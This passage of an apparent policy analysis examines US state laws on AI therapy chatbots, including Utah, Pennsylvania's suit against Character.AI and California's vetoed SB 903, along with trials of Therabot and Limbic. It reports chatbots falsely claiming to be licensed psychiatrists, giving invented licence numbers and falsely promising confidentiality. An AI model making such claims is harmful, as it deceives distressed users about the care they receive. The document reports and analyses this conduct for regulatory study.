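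A general assistant could meet both conditions. Someone who tells an assistant about a panic attack is having the sort of conversation that people have with therapists. The company doesn't need to have advertised the assistant for mental health, because it is enough that a reasonable person would believe it can help "manage" a condition, and helping someone manage a condition is an easy standard to meet. That belief becomes harder to call unreasonable as more people use assistants this way.

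The opposite reading is that legislators had a particular type of product in mind. Most people wouldn't call a program a mental health chatbot if they use it mainly for emails and spreadsheets, and an operator can have its assistant tell users that it isn't a therapist. Still, the two readings are more evenly balanced than in Nevada. A court would also have less reason to avoid the broad reading, because it would require the operator to follow some rules rather than leave the state.

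The rules mostly cover privacy and honesty. A supplier may not sell or share users' identifiable health information or anything they type, with exceptions for a user's health-care provider or insurer and for contractors who keep the chatbot running. It also may not use what users type to choose advertisements for them. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*, the chatbot may promote a specific product only if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship, though it may always suggest seeing a licensed professional. It must disclose that it is AI before the first use, again after seven days without use, and whenever the user asks.

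Utah's rule on selling data has become more relevant since it passed. When Character.AI's bankruptcy put its users' chats up for sale in 2026, the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge about how sensitive they were. Rijo (2026) reports in *What the therapist bot heard* that the federation named data brokers and advertising companies among the risks. A character that presents itself as a therapist probably meets Utah's definition, so the state could cite a specific statute against such a sale, while most states would have to rely on general privacy law.

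MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* puts the maximum administrative fine at $2,500 per violation. The state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the rules and can seek a court order. Users have no right to sue under the act.

### A defence in exchange for a safety policy

None of those rules covers the quality of the chatbot's replies. Utah addresses that separately in the *Mental health chatbots* section of its code, which gives suppliers an affirmative defence. A supplier that the state accuses of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, including practising without a licence, can avoid liability by proving that it had a proper safety policy and followed it.

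The supplier must have put the policy in writing, filed it with the state and complied with it at the time of the alleged violation. It must also keep records of how it developed the chatbot, including the underlying models and training data. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, and how the chatbot responds when a user is at acute risk of physical harm. The policy must also put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

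The testing has to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. Taken literally, that is a demanding standard. Suppose one therapy client in 1,000 had a serious crisis during a study. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, and few suppliers could run a study that large. In practice a supplier would describe a more modest procedure, such as having clinicians read test conversations, and the defence doesn't require a state official to approve that procedure.

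One objection to Utah's law is that it leaves clinical safety voluntary. A supplier that consults no therapist, tests nothing and has no plan for suicidal users breaks none of HB 452's mandatory rules. In the 2 a.m. case, the act requires the chatbot to have disclosed that it is software but not to mention a crisis line. The defence gives a supplier little reason to write the policy unless it fears a licensing case accusing its chatbot of practising therapy. The defence also doesn't protect a supplier if a family sues over a death, although having followed the policy might help show that it took care.

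One objection to a ban is that it removes careful products along with careless ones. Illinois and Nevada give a company no reason to hire clinicians for a therapy chatbot, because no amount of supervision would make it lawful. Utah's law keeps supervised tools available and rewards their makers for documenting how they will handle a crisis. The objection is strongest for people who would otherwise use a general assistant or nothing, and weaker for people who could see a therapist.

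The reply supports Utah's decision to allow therapy chatbots, but not its decision to make the crisis procedure optional. Utah could have allowed the chatbots and required the procedure, as most of the chatbot laws that states passed in 2026 do for other kinds of chatbot. A requirement would burden small suppliers, though presumably less than a ban would. The number of suppliers that have filed a policy to gain the legal defence would be good evidence of how well the arrangement works. If almost none have, the defence has made little difference to safety.

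### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist character

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in the state's Commonwealth Court. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes one conversation between an investigator in Harrisburg and a Character.AI character. The investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and, from a large number of results, chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

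The investigator told the chatbot they felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot brought up depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. When the investigator asked if the chatbot could assess whether medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It later claimed that it had studied medicine at Imperial College London, had practised for seven years and was registered in the United Kingdom. When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a number that is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

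Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or "hold forth as authorized" to practise it, whether through a title or otherwise. The state argues that the company breaks this law by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor while talking with the public. The company is the defendant because a character can't hold a licence or obey a court order.

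Brown notes in *No AI Law, No Problem* that the suit doesn't rely on a new AI statute, and argues that existing licensing laws probably apply to AI tools as they do to people. Every state licenses doctors, so other states could bring similar cases without waiting for new laws. Under the act, the board also doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured, which is the hardest part of a liability suit. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the defendant to stop.

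Character.AI has publicly responded that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. This is a serious argument, because an actor who plays a doctor isn't practising medicine, and the investigator had chosen a scene with a doctor and a patient in it. The state can answer that people ask whether a doctor is licensed in their own state to find out whether the doctor is real, and that an answer in character defeats that purpose. The passages of the act that the petition quotes make no exception for disclaimers.

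A second dispute might be over who wrote the chatbot's claims. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and users write many of the characters on Character.AI. If a user wrote Emilie's description, the company could try to claim that protection for the words "Doctor of psychiatry". That would be harder for the licence number, which the company's own model generated during the conversation.

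The suit also reaches only part of the platform. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes characters that could present themselves as doctors, psychologists and therapists. A law on the practice of medicine fits a fake psychiatrist well, but a case over a character that claims to be a psychologist or a social worker would have to use a different licensing law.

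### What the state wants, and what the bankruptcy changes

The petition asks for an order that the company cease and desist from the unlawful practice of medicine, but not for fines or damages. The state also said it was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would restrain the company while the case continues (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*). Fortune (2026) reported that Governor Josh Shapiro's administration called the suit the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor.

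The petition doesn't specify what the company would have to change. The company could delete every character with a medical title or block any reply that claims a licence, but even doing both could miss some cases. The same announcement lists proposals in the governor's budget that would go beyond what the licensing suit could achieve, such as parental consent, periodic reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and a duty to act when a child mentions self-harm.

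The case appears to be undecided, and the company's bankruptcy filing on 12 October 2026 has made the outcome harder to predict. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company, but an exception lets governments enforcing their regulatory powers pursue an injunction, though not collect money. Pennsylvania's suit asks only for an injunction, so the exception should apply. States can't take that for granted, though. In September 2026 a bankruptcy judge chided New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that a suit over gun kits was immune from the pause, according to Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit*.

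Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, told the bankruptcy court what they expected of any buyer. *Explaining notice of interest* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they attached the Pennsylvania petition as an exhibit and reserved the right to bring separate proceedings. Their conditions include crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). These conditions are more specific than anything in Pennsylvania's petition, but the notice doesn't bind a buyer.

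Character Technologies has since named a winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, and announced that the platform would keep operating under its new owner (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). If the sale closes before the Commonwealth Court rules, an order against Character Technologies might bind a company that no longer runs the chatbot, and Pennsylvania might have to add the buyer to the suit or bring a new one.

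### What a rule about claims catches and misses

False licence claims are easy to find: Pennsylvania's investigator needed only a free account and one conversation. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, repeated the exercise for the news organisation Spotlight PA with ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Bots on five of them (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when prompted. The problem therefore extends well beyond Character.AI, and a state relying on lawsuits would have to sue one operator after another. The test doesn't show how often ordinary users run into such claims, because the reporter sometimes had to write the doctor persona first. The Pennsylvania Department of State has also set up a public form, *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot*, which states that no chatbot holds a licence for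 any health profession in the state.

A chatbot's false claim to be licensed can do harm whatever advice comes with it, because someone who believes a psychiatrist has assessed them has less reason to see a real one. Rules against such claims are also probably safer in court than rules about advice. After *Chiles*, a court may find that a state restricting what a counsellor can tell a client is regulating a viewpoint, but "I hold licence number PS306189" is a factual statement that is either true or false. California's AB 489, which bars AI systems from implying that they hold a health-care licence, has the same advantage.

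Other claims are less direct. In tests that the Consumer Federation of America published in January 2026, the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential, Rijo reports. One promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". Colorado's act explicitly forbids that promise. Nevada would have to argue that promising confidentiality implies professional care, which is plausible for a character that calls itself a therapist and weaker for one that doesn't. Pennsylvania's theory is the hardest to apply, since a promise to keep a secret isn't a claim to hold a medical licence.

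Suppose the chatbot that answers the 19-year-old never mentions a profession. It asks how long life has felt pointless and whether they are sleeping, suggests one small task for the morning, and asks the next day how it went. This is much closer to what a therapist does than Emilie's claim about Imperial College was. Tennessee's rule doesn't apply, because nobody has represented the chatbot as a professional. In Nevada, an app built for this purpose breaks the second ban, but a general assistant probably doesn't. Utah's definition can cover the conversation even if nobody makes such a claim, but the consequences are a notice that the user is talking to software and some limits on data and advertising.

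Pennsylvania could in principle act against this chatbot too, since its act forbids practising medicine without a licence as well as pretending to be a doctor. The state's petition mentions that Emilie brought up depression and offered an assessment, but the legal argument rests on the title and the false licence number. This was sensible, because proving that a conversation amounted to practising medicine would probably require expert testimony on the line between sympathy and diagnosis, whereas anyone can check a licence number against a register.

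The easiest way for an operator to respond to a rule about claiming to be a therapist is to train the model to deny being one and change nothing else. Users would then know they were confiding in unlicensed software, which is an improvement. But the rest of the conversation could go as before, including a bad answer to someone close to suicide.

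## California's SB 903: a therapist-AI bill passed and vetoed

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred companies from presenting AI systems as licensed health professionals. Three weeks later, Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced SB 903, which would have gone further by limiting what therapists, clinics and chatbot companies could let AI do in psychotherapy. Both houses passed it almost unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

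Padilla modelled the bill on the Illinois act and gave it the same title. Legislators then amended it four times. CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026) collects the versions, the votes and the committee analyses.

| Version | Rule for companies that offer therapy | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Nobody may offer therapy, with or without AI, unless a licence holder conducts it | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
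| 7 April | Same | Enforcement by licensing boards, with no set fine; limits on AI triage; shared responsibility for employers |
| 8 June | Nobody may advertise or purport to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot | Exemption for any tool the FDA has reviewed |
| 2 July | Same, and anyone who provides psychotherapy may use AI only for support tasks | Professional approval lifts most limits; narrower FDA exemption |
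| 21 August | Same | Exceptions for questionnaires, referrals and scheduling; protection for clinicians whose employers impose a tool |

The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 in May. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 on 30 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 40 to 0 the next day. A press release from Padilla's office, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4, but the official roll call and LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) both list 74 to 1, with four members not voting. The press release may have used a provisional tally.

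### What the final bill would have done

The enrolled text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, has two main parts. The first covers anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy. They could use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, the categories California borrowed from Illinois. Without a licensed professional's review and approval, they could not let AI:

1. make therapeutic decisions;
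2. communicate therapeutically with patients, unless the FDA had approved or cleared the tool for that use and it complied with HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law;
3. produce diagnoses, assessment results or treatment plans;
4. detect emotions or mental states;
5. carry out triage or screening, meaning an assessment of how urgently someone needs psychotherapy, or what kind and level they need.

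This is looser than Illinois's law, which bars therapists from using software to detect emotions even if its output is reviewed. California's bill also covered psychiatrists. It required the client's consent before AI recorded or transcribed a session, but verbal consent was enough if the clinician documented it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) asked for written consent, because a signature helps to settle later disputes. The board licenses the state's family therapists, clinical social workers and counsellors, and would have had to investigate those disputes.

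In the 2 a.m. case, a clinic's software could have suggested that the 19-year-old talk to a licensed professional, a response the bill expressly allowed for "serious mental health concerns". But if the software had judged the message urgent enough to wake the clinician on call, it would have been doing triage, which required approval from a professional, who was asleep. The clinic could have argued that its clinicians had approved the alert rule in advance, but the bill's text is unclear on whether they could approve a rule or only each decision.

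The second part of the bill would have banned advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that the chatbot is a therapist. The bill used the definition of a companion chatbot in SB 243, the state's 2025 law on these products. A companion chatbot that consoled the 19-year-old all night without calling it therapy would not have broken this rule.

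A therapy app that only leads users through exercises might not be a companion chatbot. It would instead have conflicted with the first part of the bill, because a company that provides psychotherapy could use AI only for support tasks, which do not include treating depression. The Board of Behavioral Sciences had asked legislators to consider allowing skill-building apps that clients use alongside a therapist. Its staff concluded in August that the bill still did not address these apps, unless they counted as self-help materials.

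Some descriptions of the bill still included a ban that the Assembly had removed in June, on offering psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. Sponsors described the ban in a letter quoted for a July hearing, and the Senate's floor analysis repeated the description even after the veto. The error matters less than it might seem, because the July limit on providers would have had much the same effect on therapy apps.

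### Who answers for a tool the employer chose

SB 903 would have divided responsibility for AI use between clinicians and their employers, whereas Illinois holds therapists responsible for all of an AI system's output. Clinicians would have been responsible for their own use of AI and for its use by people they supervise. An employer that required or authorised a tool would have had to ensure that the tool's deployment complied with the bill and direct clinicians to use it lawfully.

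The August amendment went further by barring licensing boards from disciplining a clinician for a violation that resulted solely from a feature outside the clinician's control, if the employer had "expressly or effectively" required the tool. If a hospital's record system rated every patient's mood from the session recording and a psychologist couldn't turn that off, only the hospital would be responsible. If the hospital offered the feature and the psychologist switched it on, both would be responsible. "Effectively" would presumably cover a clinic that never orders anyone to use note-taking software but leaves no time between appointments to write notes by hand.

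The bill protected clinicians more firmly than it held employers liable. The Board of Behavioral Sciences wrote that it was unclear who would have jurisdiction over employers. The August text let the director of the state's Department of Consumer Affairs choose a board in unclear cases. Boards could seek a court order, but the bill set no fine.

The board expected about 150 more complaints a year about its licensees, a 5% increase, and asked for one half-time analyst to handle them. It had received a few complaints about AI in the past year. One concerned a therapist who used AI note-taking after the client had refused it, another a therapist who accidentally pasted a client's identifying details into an AI tool, and a third a therapist who used AI to guide a session. Clients do sometimes notice these uses of AI, but three complaints can't show how often they go unnoticed.

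### Two drafting mistakes in the June text

Before a hearing on 1 July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to what Padilla intended. The committee's *SB 903* (2026) explains two problems the amendments fixed.

The June text defined "use of artificial intelligence" as using it to help with administrative or supplementary support, and restricted that use. A company that handed therapy over to a chatbot entirely would not be "using" AI under this definition, so it could have argued that the bill did not restrict it. A court might well have ruled against the company anyway, because the same text separately barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions and from most therapeutic communication. The July version deleted the definition and allowed anyone providing psychotherapy to use AI only for those two kinds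 of support.

The other problem was that a broad exemption made a narrower one redundant. The June text let AI communicate therapeutically with patients if the FDA had approved the tool for that purpose and it complied with HIPAA. A later clause exempted any tool the FDA had reviewed from the whole bill, provided people used it as the agency had authorised. The maker of such a tool would not have needed the narrow exemption, and could also have ignored the consent rule and the limits on triage. The committee deleted the broad exemption and widened the narrow one from "approved" tools to "approved or cleared" ones. That helps companies, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves, but few chatbots could have benefited soon. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, had closed its consumer app in 2025, partly because of problems with FDA authorisation.

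### Was AI psychotherapy already illegal?

The sponsors included the state associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, an association of behavioural-health providers, and a health workers' union. They argued that Californians were encountering products presented as AI therapists that resemble clinical care. They also argued that software which relies on statistical patterns can't reliably recognise a crisis, whereas a licence ties therapy to a person whom a board can regulate. Padilla's office added that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers, and gave this as the reason people turn to chatbots. The shortage is also a reason to be careful about removing chatbots.

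The California Hospital Association and the California Medical Association jointly replied that the bill's central section was probably redundant because existing licensing and scope-of-practice laws already prohibit psychotherapy delivered by AI. They argued that the section would add little protection against AI therapists but would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care.

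AB 489 supports part of this reply. It makes the state's protections for professional titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. It also forbids any wording, in advertising or in the system's own output, that implies a licensed human is providing the care. Each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation, and licensing boards can go to court to stop it. A chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychologist was therefore illegal in California even without SB 903, though enforcement was less certain. In April, an analysis for the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) hearing noted that concerns about chatbots claiming to be licensed remained despite recent legislation, but AB 489 had been in force for less than four months.

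Like Tennessee's rule about claims, AB 489 doesn't cover treatment by a chatbot that is truthfully presented as software. Even the slogan "AI therapy" is arguably lawful, since customers can tell from it that no human is providing the care. SB 903 would have banned that slogan for companion chatbots.

For the treatment itself, the associations had to rely on older laws against practising psychology, counselling or medicine without a licence. Those laws may well apply to a company that runs a chatbot, but nobody has tested that reading. The letter, as the committee quoted it, cites no case in which California had used them that way, and Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, which rests mainly on a false title, hasn't settled the question. The Board of Behavioral Sciences also found it unclear which board would act against a chatbot that provides therapy without naming a profession. The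 California Board of Psychology already enforces one of the older laws and still supported SB 903, which suggests it didn't consider the bill redundant.

The complaint about screening tools was better founded, although the August amendments addressed some of it. They let software schedule appointments, give patients a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a professional, all without prior approval. Software still couldn't use the score to judge how urgently someone needed care. A program could have scored a clinic's 300 new intake forms overnight, but it couldn't have put the highest scores at the top of the list unless a professional approved. Supporters could answer that mistakes in ranking patients do the most harm, because someone who scores low after playing down their symptoms could wait for weeks.

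Telehealth companies and technology lobbyists also opposed the bill. In April, Teladoc Health objected that it would restrict onboarding systems that providers had used for years and AI journals that patients fill in between sessions. The Medical Board of California, which took no position in that analysis, pointed out that the definition of psychotherapy services was broad enough to include prescribing medication. It also asked for evidence of how the Illinois law had worked, but doubted that enough time had passed to tell.

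### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom supported the aim of setting guardrails for AI in health care, but he called the bill "overly broad" and said it would "drastically limit" clinicians' use of tools that benefit care today, including by requiring direct approval for routine screening determinations. This is close to the hospital and medical associations' complaint. He also said the definition of "psychotherapy services" was "poorly crafted" and would capture general-purpose AI systems not structured or deployed to deliver such care.

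In his veto message, Newsom discussed access to care in terms of therapists' productivity, saying that AI tools give clinicians more time with patients or let them see more patients. He didn't argue that Californians would lose therapy chatbots they depend on or turn to general assistants instead, so the veto isn't official support for the displacement objection. He mentioned general-purpose systems only as products the bill should not cover. He neither endorsed the associations' claim that AI psychotherapy is already illegal nor objected to the ban on advertising therapy through companion chatbots.

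The second objection is weaker than the first. The bill defined psychotherapy services as those "provided to diagnose or treat" a mental health or substance use disorder, which is narrower than the Illinois definition because it leaves out "improve". As in Illinois, a company could argue that it doesn't provide a general assistant in order to treat anyone, and the bill had the same exemption for self-help materials. Still, the definition did not require a company to present its product as therapy. If a court decided that an assistant coaching a depressed user through exercises was treating a disorder, that use would have been unlawful, because the bill would have let the operator use AI only for support tasks. Newsom had reason to worry about that outcome, but he described it as certain when it depended on an unlikely reading that one added sentence could have ruled out.

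Newsom had made a similar complaint in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, because its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban. But three weeks before vetoing SB 903, he signed SB 1119, which adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

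### What AB 1979 does instead

Newsom also signed AB 1979, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026), a guide for people who use AI at work. In his veto message, he refers to unnamed, recently signed legislation meant to reduce bias and keep technology from undermining care. AB 1979 fits part of that description.

According to the Board of Behavioral Sciences' summary, AB 1979 as it stood in August required health facilities, clinics and group practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals could still exercise independent judgement when software that supports clinical decisions informed a patient's care. The bill also barred the use of AI to direct unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a licence, and barred AI from doing such work independently.

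AB 1979 therefore applies to psychotherapy in a clinic as it does to other care, and a clinic that let a chatbot conduct therapy by itself would probably break it. As the board describes it, the law has no special consent rule for recorded sessions, no limit on detecting emotions and no rule about advertising therapy. It also seems to be aimed at health-care organisations, so a company that runs a therapy app without a clinic or clinicians may fall outside it. That company would be subject to AB 489 and the untested licensing laws.

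On paper, the legislature had enough votes to override the veto, but GovBuddy notes that overrides are rare in California, and the two-year session has since ended. In his veto message, Newsom encouraged Padilla to try again next year. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor would decide on any new bill.

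## Woebot, Ash and Therabot: what happens to purpose-built therapy tools

SB 903 would have let clinics use a chatbot for therapy if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that purpose. The FDA has not authorised any generative chatbot, meaning one that composes its own replies, for a mental-health condition. A company that builds one can seek authorisation, sell it as something other than treatment, or give up.

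### Woebot and the reasons for its closure

Woebot, which launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, answered users with responses that people had scripted in advance. The responses drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Scripting kept Woebot from falsely claiming to have a medical degree, but it also limited how the chatbot could respond to messages nobody had anticipated. In an early study of 70 college students, those who used Woebot for two weeks had lower depression and anxiety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 903. The consumer app served about 1.5 million people.

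Woebot Health retired the app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told STAT that it shut down because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements (Aguilar, 2025). Those requirements had been a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The Assembly analysis, which relies on Aguilar's reporting, also cites competition from large language models such as ChatGPT as a reason.

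Other evidence fits the first reason fairly well. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression "Breakthrough" status, which gives a company closer contact with reviewers but doesn't authorise it to sell the product. The Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study* notes that the agency had not evaluated, cleared or approved Woebot's versions for adults, adolescents or maternal health. In November 2025, executives of two other small companies complained to FDA advisers that reviews were long and costly, though their companies would benefit from shorter ones.

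But the FDA didn't order the app to close, and Woebot had operated for eight years without authorisation. The lack of authorisation probably hurt Woebot most by limiting who would pay for it. At the same November meeting, Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, said insurers favoured prescription apps that the FDA has cleared. He said they did not yet cover standalone conversational tools and worried that people soon stop using most digital tools.

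The evidence for the second reason is weaker. Nobody has published figures showing that Woebot lost users to ChatGPT, although the timing fits. ChatGPT had been available for two and a half years, and a scripted chatbot must have seemed stiff beside it. State bans on AI therapy probably had nothing to do with the closure, because the company announced it in April 2025, before the Nevada and Illinois laws took effect.

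Such products also disappear for reasons other than regulation. Lazzaro (2025) reported in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* that Joe Braidwood closed the therapy app Yara AI after deciding it was too dangerous.

### Why a claim to treat brings in the FDA

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental-health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. Some devices need the agency's permission before they go on sale. For others that pose little risk, the agency uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it chooses not to enforce some requirements.

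A company usually needs one of three kinds of FDA permission. The 510(k) route is for a device much like one already on the market and leads to a clearance. De Novo review is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval, the most demanding route, is for the riskiest devices.

General wellness products fall outside this system if they carry little risk and make no claim about a disease. The FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026. According to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), the guidance covers claims about managing stress or mental acuity, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder takes a product out of the category. Moen, who makes a wellness app, also points out that the guidance never mentions AI.

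So a company can promise that its chatbot will help you "handle stress" and avoid review, while a competitor with the same software needs permission if it promises to treat anxiety. A general assistant is even further from needing permission, because its maker sells it for every kind of task and doesn't state that it is meant to treat anyone. Even if millions of people use it for depression, its stated purpose doesn't change. The chair opened the November 2025 meeting by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion.

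The research institute Data & Society objected to the FDA's approach. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025), in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, argue that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use". A maker's stated purpose is a reasonable guide to what a blood-pressure cuff is for, but a much poorer guide to an open-ended conversation, where the user chooses the subject.

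### Ash left Illinois and Earkick changed its label

When the Illinois act took effect in August 2025, Slingshot AI stopped people in the state from setting up a profile on Ash, its generative chatbot. A pop-up told them that Illinois was still working out its policies on services like Ash, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Ash carried a disclaimer that it could not replace professional care, but the company marketed it as the "first AI designed for therapy".

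By late September the company's message to users was angrier. The company asked them to email their legislators and complained that "misguided legislation" had banned Ash and similar products but left the chatbots it was meant to target "free to cause harm", according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. This is the displacement objection, made by a company that had lost customers because of the law.

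That November, Slingshot AI described Ash to the FDA's advisers as a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships. Its slides quoted a help page stating that Ash isn't designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. Thomas Hull, who spoke for the company, asked the committee to affirm that generative wellness products can count as low risk under existing guidance. That position suits a company that wants to avoid device review, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier slogan about therapy.

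The slides also compare Ash with an unnamed AI "not designed for wellbeing". In one example, a user who has lost a job and a partner asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The other AI gives the building's name and height, while Ash asks whether the user is thinking of self-harm. In a second example, the other AI agrees that it can act as a "therapist-style helper", while Ash replies that it isn't a therapist. Slingshot chose the examples, so they can't establish how often either system responds well to such messages. They do illustrate how a general assistant can offer something close to therapy without its maker claiming that it does.

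Slingshot's other evidence is a ten-week study with researchers at New York University, which had 300 participants according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). The company reports that 72% became less lonely and 75% felt more connected to other people. The slides give no results for a comparison group, which matters because people often download an app like Ash when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better ten weeks later anyway.

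ClearHealthCosts was still describing Ash as a working product in August 2026. Whether Slingshot has since reopened it to people in Illinois is unclear.

Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed in Illinois. Its chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the act "very muddy". The company at first avoided calling the panda a therapist, but adopted the word after users put it in their reviews, because it helped the app appear in searches. Less than two months after the act took effect, Earkick dropped its therapy and medical terms, and its website changed "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care".

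Stephan told the Associated Press that Earkick doesn't diagnose anyone. The app has a panic button for calling a trusted person, and it nudges users towards a therapist if their mental health worsens. But Stephan said it was never meant for suicide prevention. If the 19-year-old opened it at 2 a.m., the new label might at least lower their expectations, but the help they got would depend on how the panda answered and whether they pressed the button.

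The new wording may not solve Earkick's legal problem. The Illinois act covers services provided to "improve" mental health as well as those that treat it, and a regulator could look at what the panda chatbot does, whatever the website calls it. Still, the two companies had much the same choice, and Earkick, which moved away from the word "therapy", kept its Illinois users.

### What the Therabot trial found

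Therabot, developed in a Dartmouth College laboratory, is supported by better evidence than Ash or Earkick. Nicholas Jacobson's team began work on it in 2019. The team first trained models on peer-support forum posts and psychotherapy transcripts, but these models gave unsafe or unhelpful replies. The team then wrote its own example conversations, based on CBT, and trained the chatbot on those.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot. The researchers recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list.

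The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more. Almost everyone in the Therabot group tried it, and those who did sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. In all three groups of patients, users' symptoms had fallen significantly more at four and eight weeks than those of people on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist.

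News reports usually quote the average falls in symptoms among Therabot users, which were 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025)). These figures don't subtract the improvement in the waiting-list group. If, to take invented numbers, the average depression score fell from 20 to 10 among users and from 20 to 15 on the waiting list, the users' score would have halved, but only five of the ten points could be credited to the app.

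Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also makes it look better than a stronger comparison would. People who get something new and expect it to help tend to report improvement, while those told to wait may feel let down. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from the effect of having any responsive app for a month. Jacobson has compared the results with those of gold-standard cognitive therapy, but the trial had no group that saw a therapist. The researchers call for an active comparison and a test against the same amount of in-person therapy.

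Trial staff monitored every message in near real time. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times when it responded inappropriately, for example by giving medical advice. At the same rate of safety interventions, 100,000 users would need about 14,000 over the same period. Ordinary users would probably need fewer, because the participants were selected for their symptoms. But the trial tested Therabot with a team of people watching it, so it doesn't show that the chatbot alone would be as safe.

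Michael Heinz, the first author, drew the same conclusion when the results came out, and warned that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. As of July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, with several further trials finishing or about to start, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Heinz and Jacobson have founded Therabot Labs to bring the app to market. It would help if researchers with no stake in the company repeated the trial.

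### Evidence from 2026

The most informative newer study concerns Limbic, a London company that adds software around a general-purpose language model. The software checks each message for risk before it reaches the model, gives the model instructions for its next step, and checks the draft reply before the patient receives it. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by Innolitics, a consultancy that advises device makers, describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March.

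The researchers recruited 227 volunteers with problems such as low mood or worry who did not report being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's software. Twenty-two CBT-trained clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. On a standard scale of therapist competence, Limbic's version averaged 4.5 and the unaided models 3.2. About three-quarters of the AI-led sessions scored in the range reached by only the top tenth of the human-led sessions.

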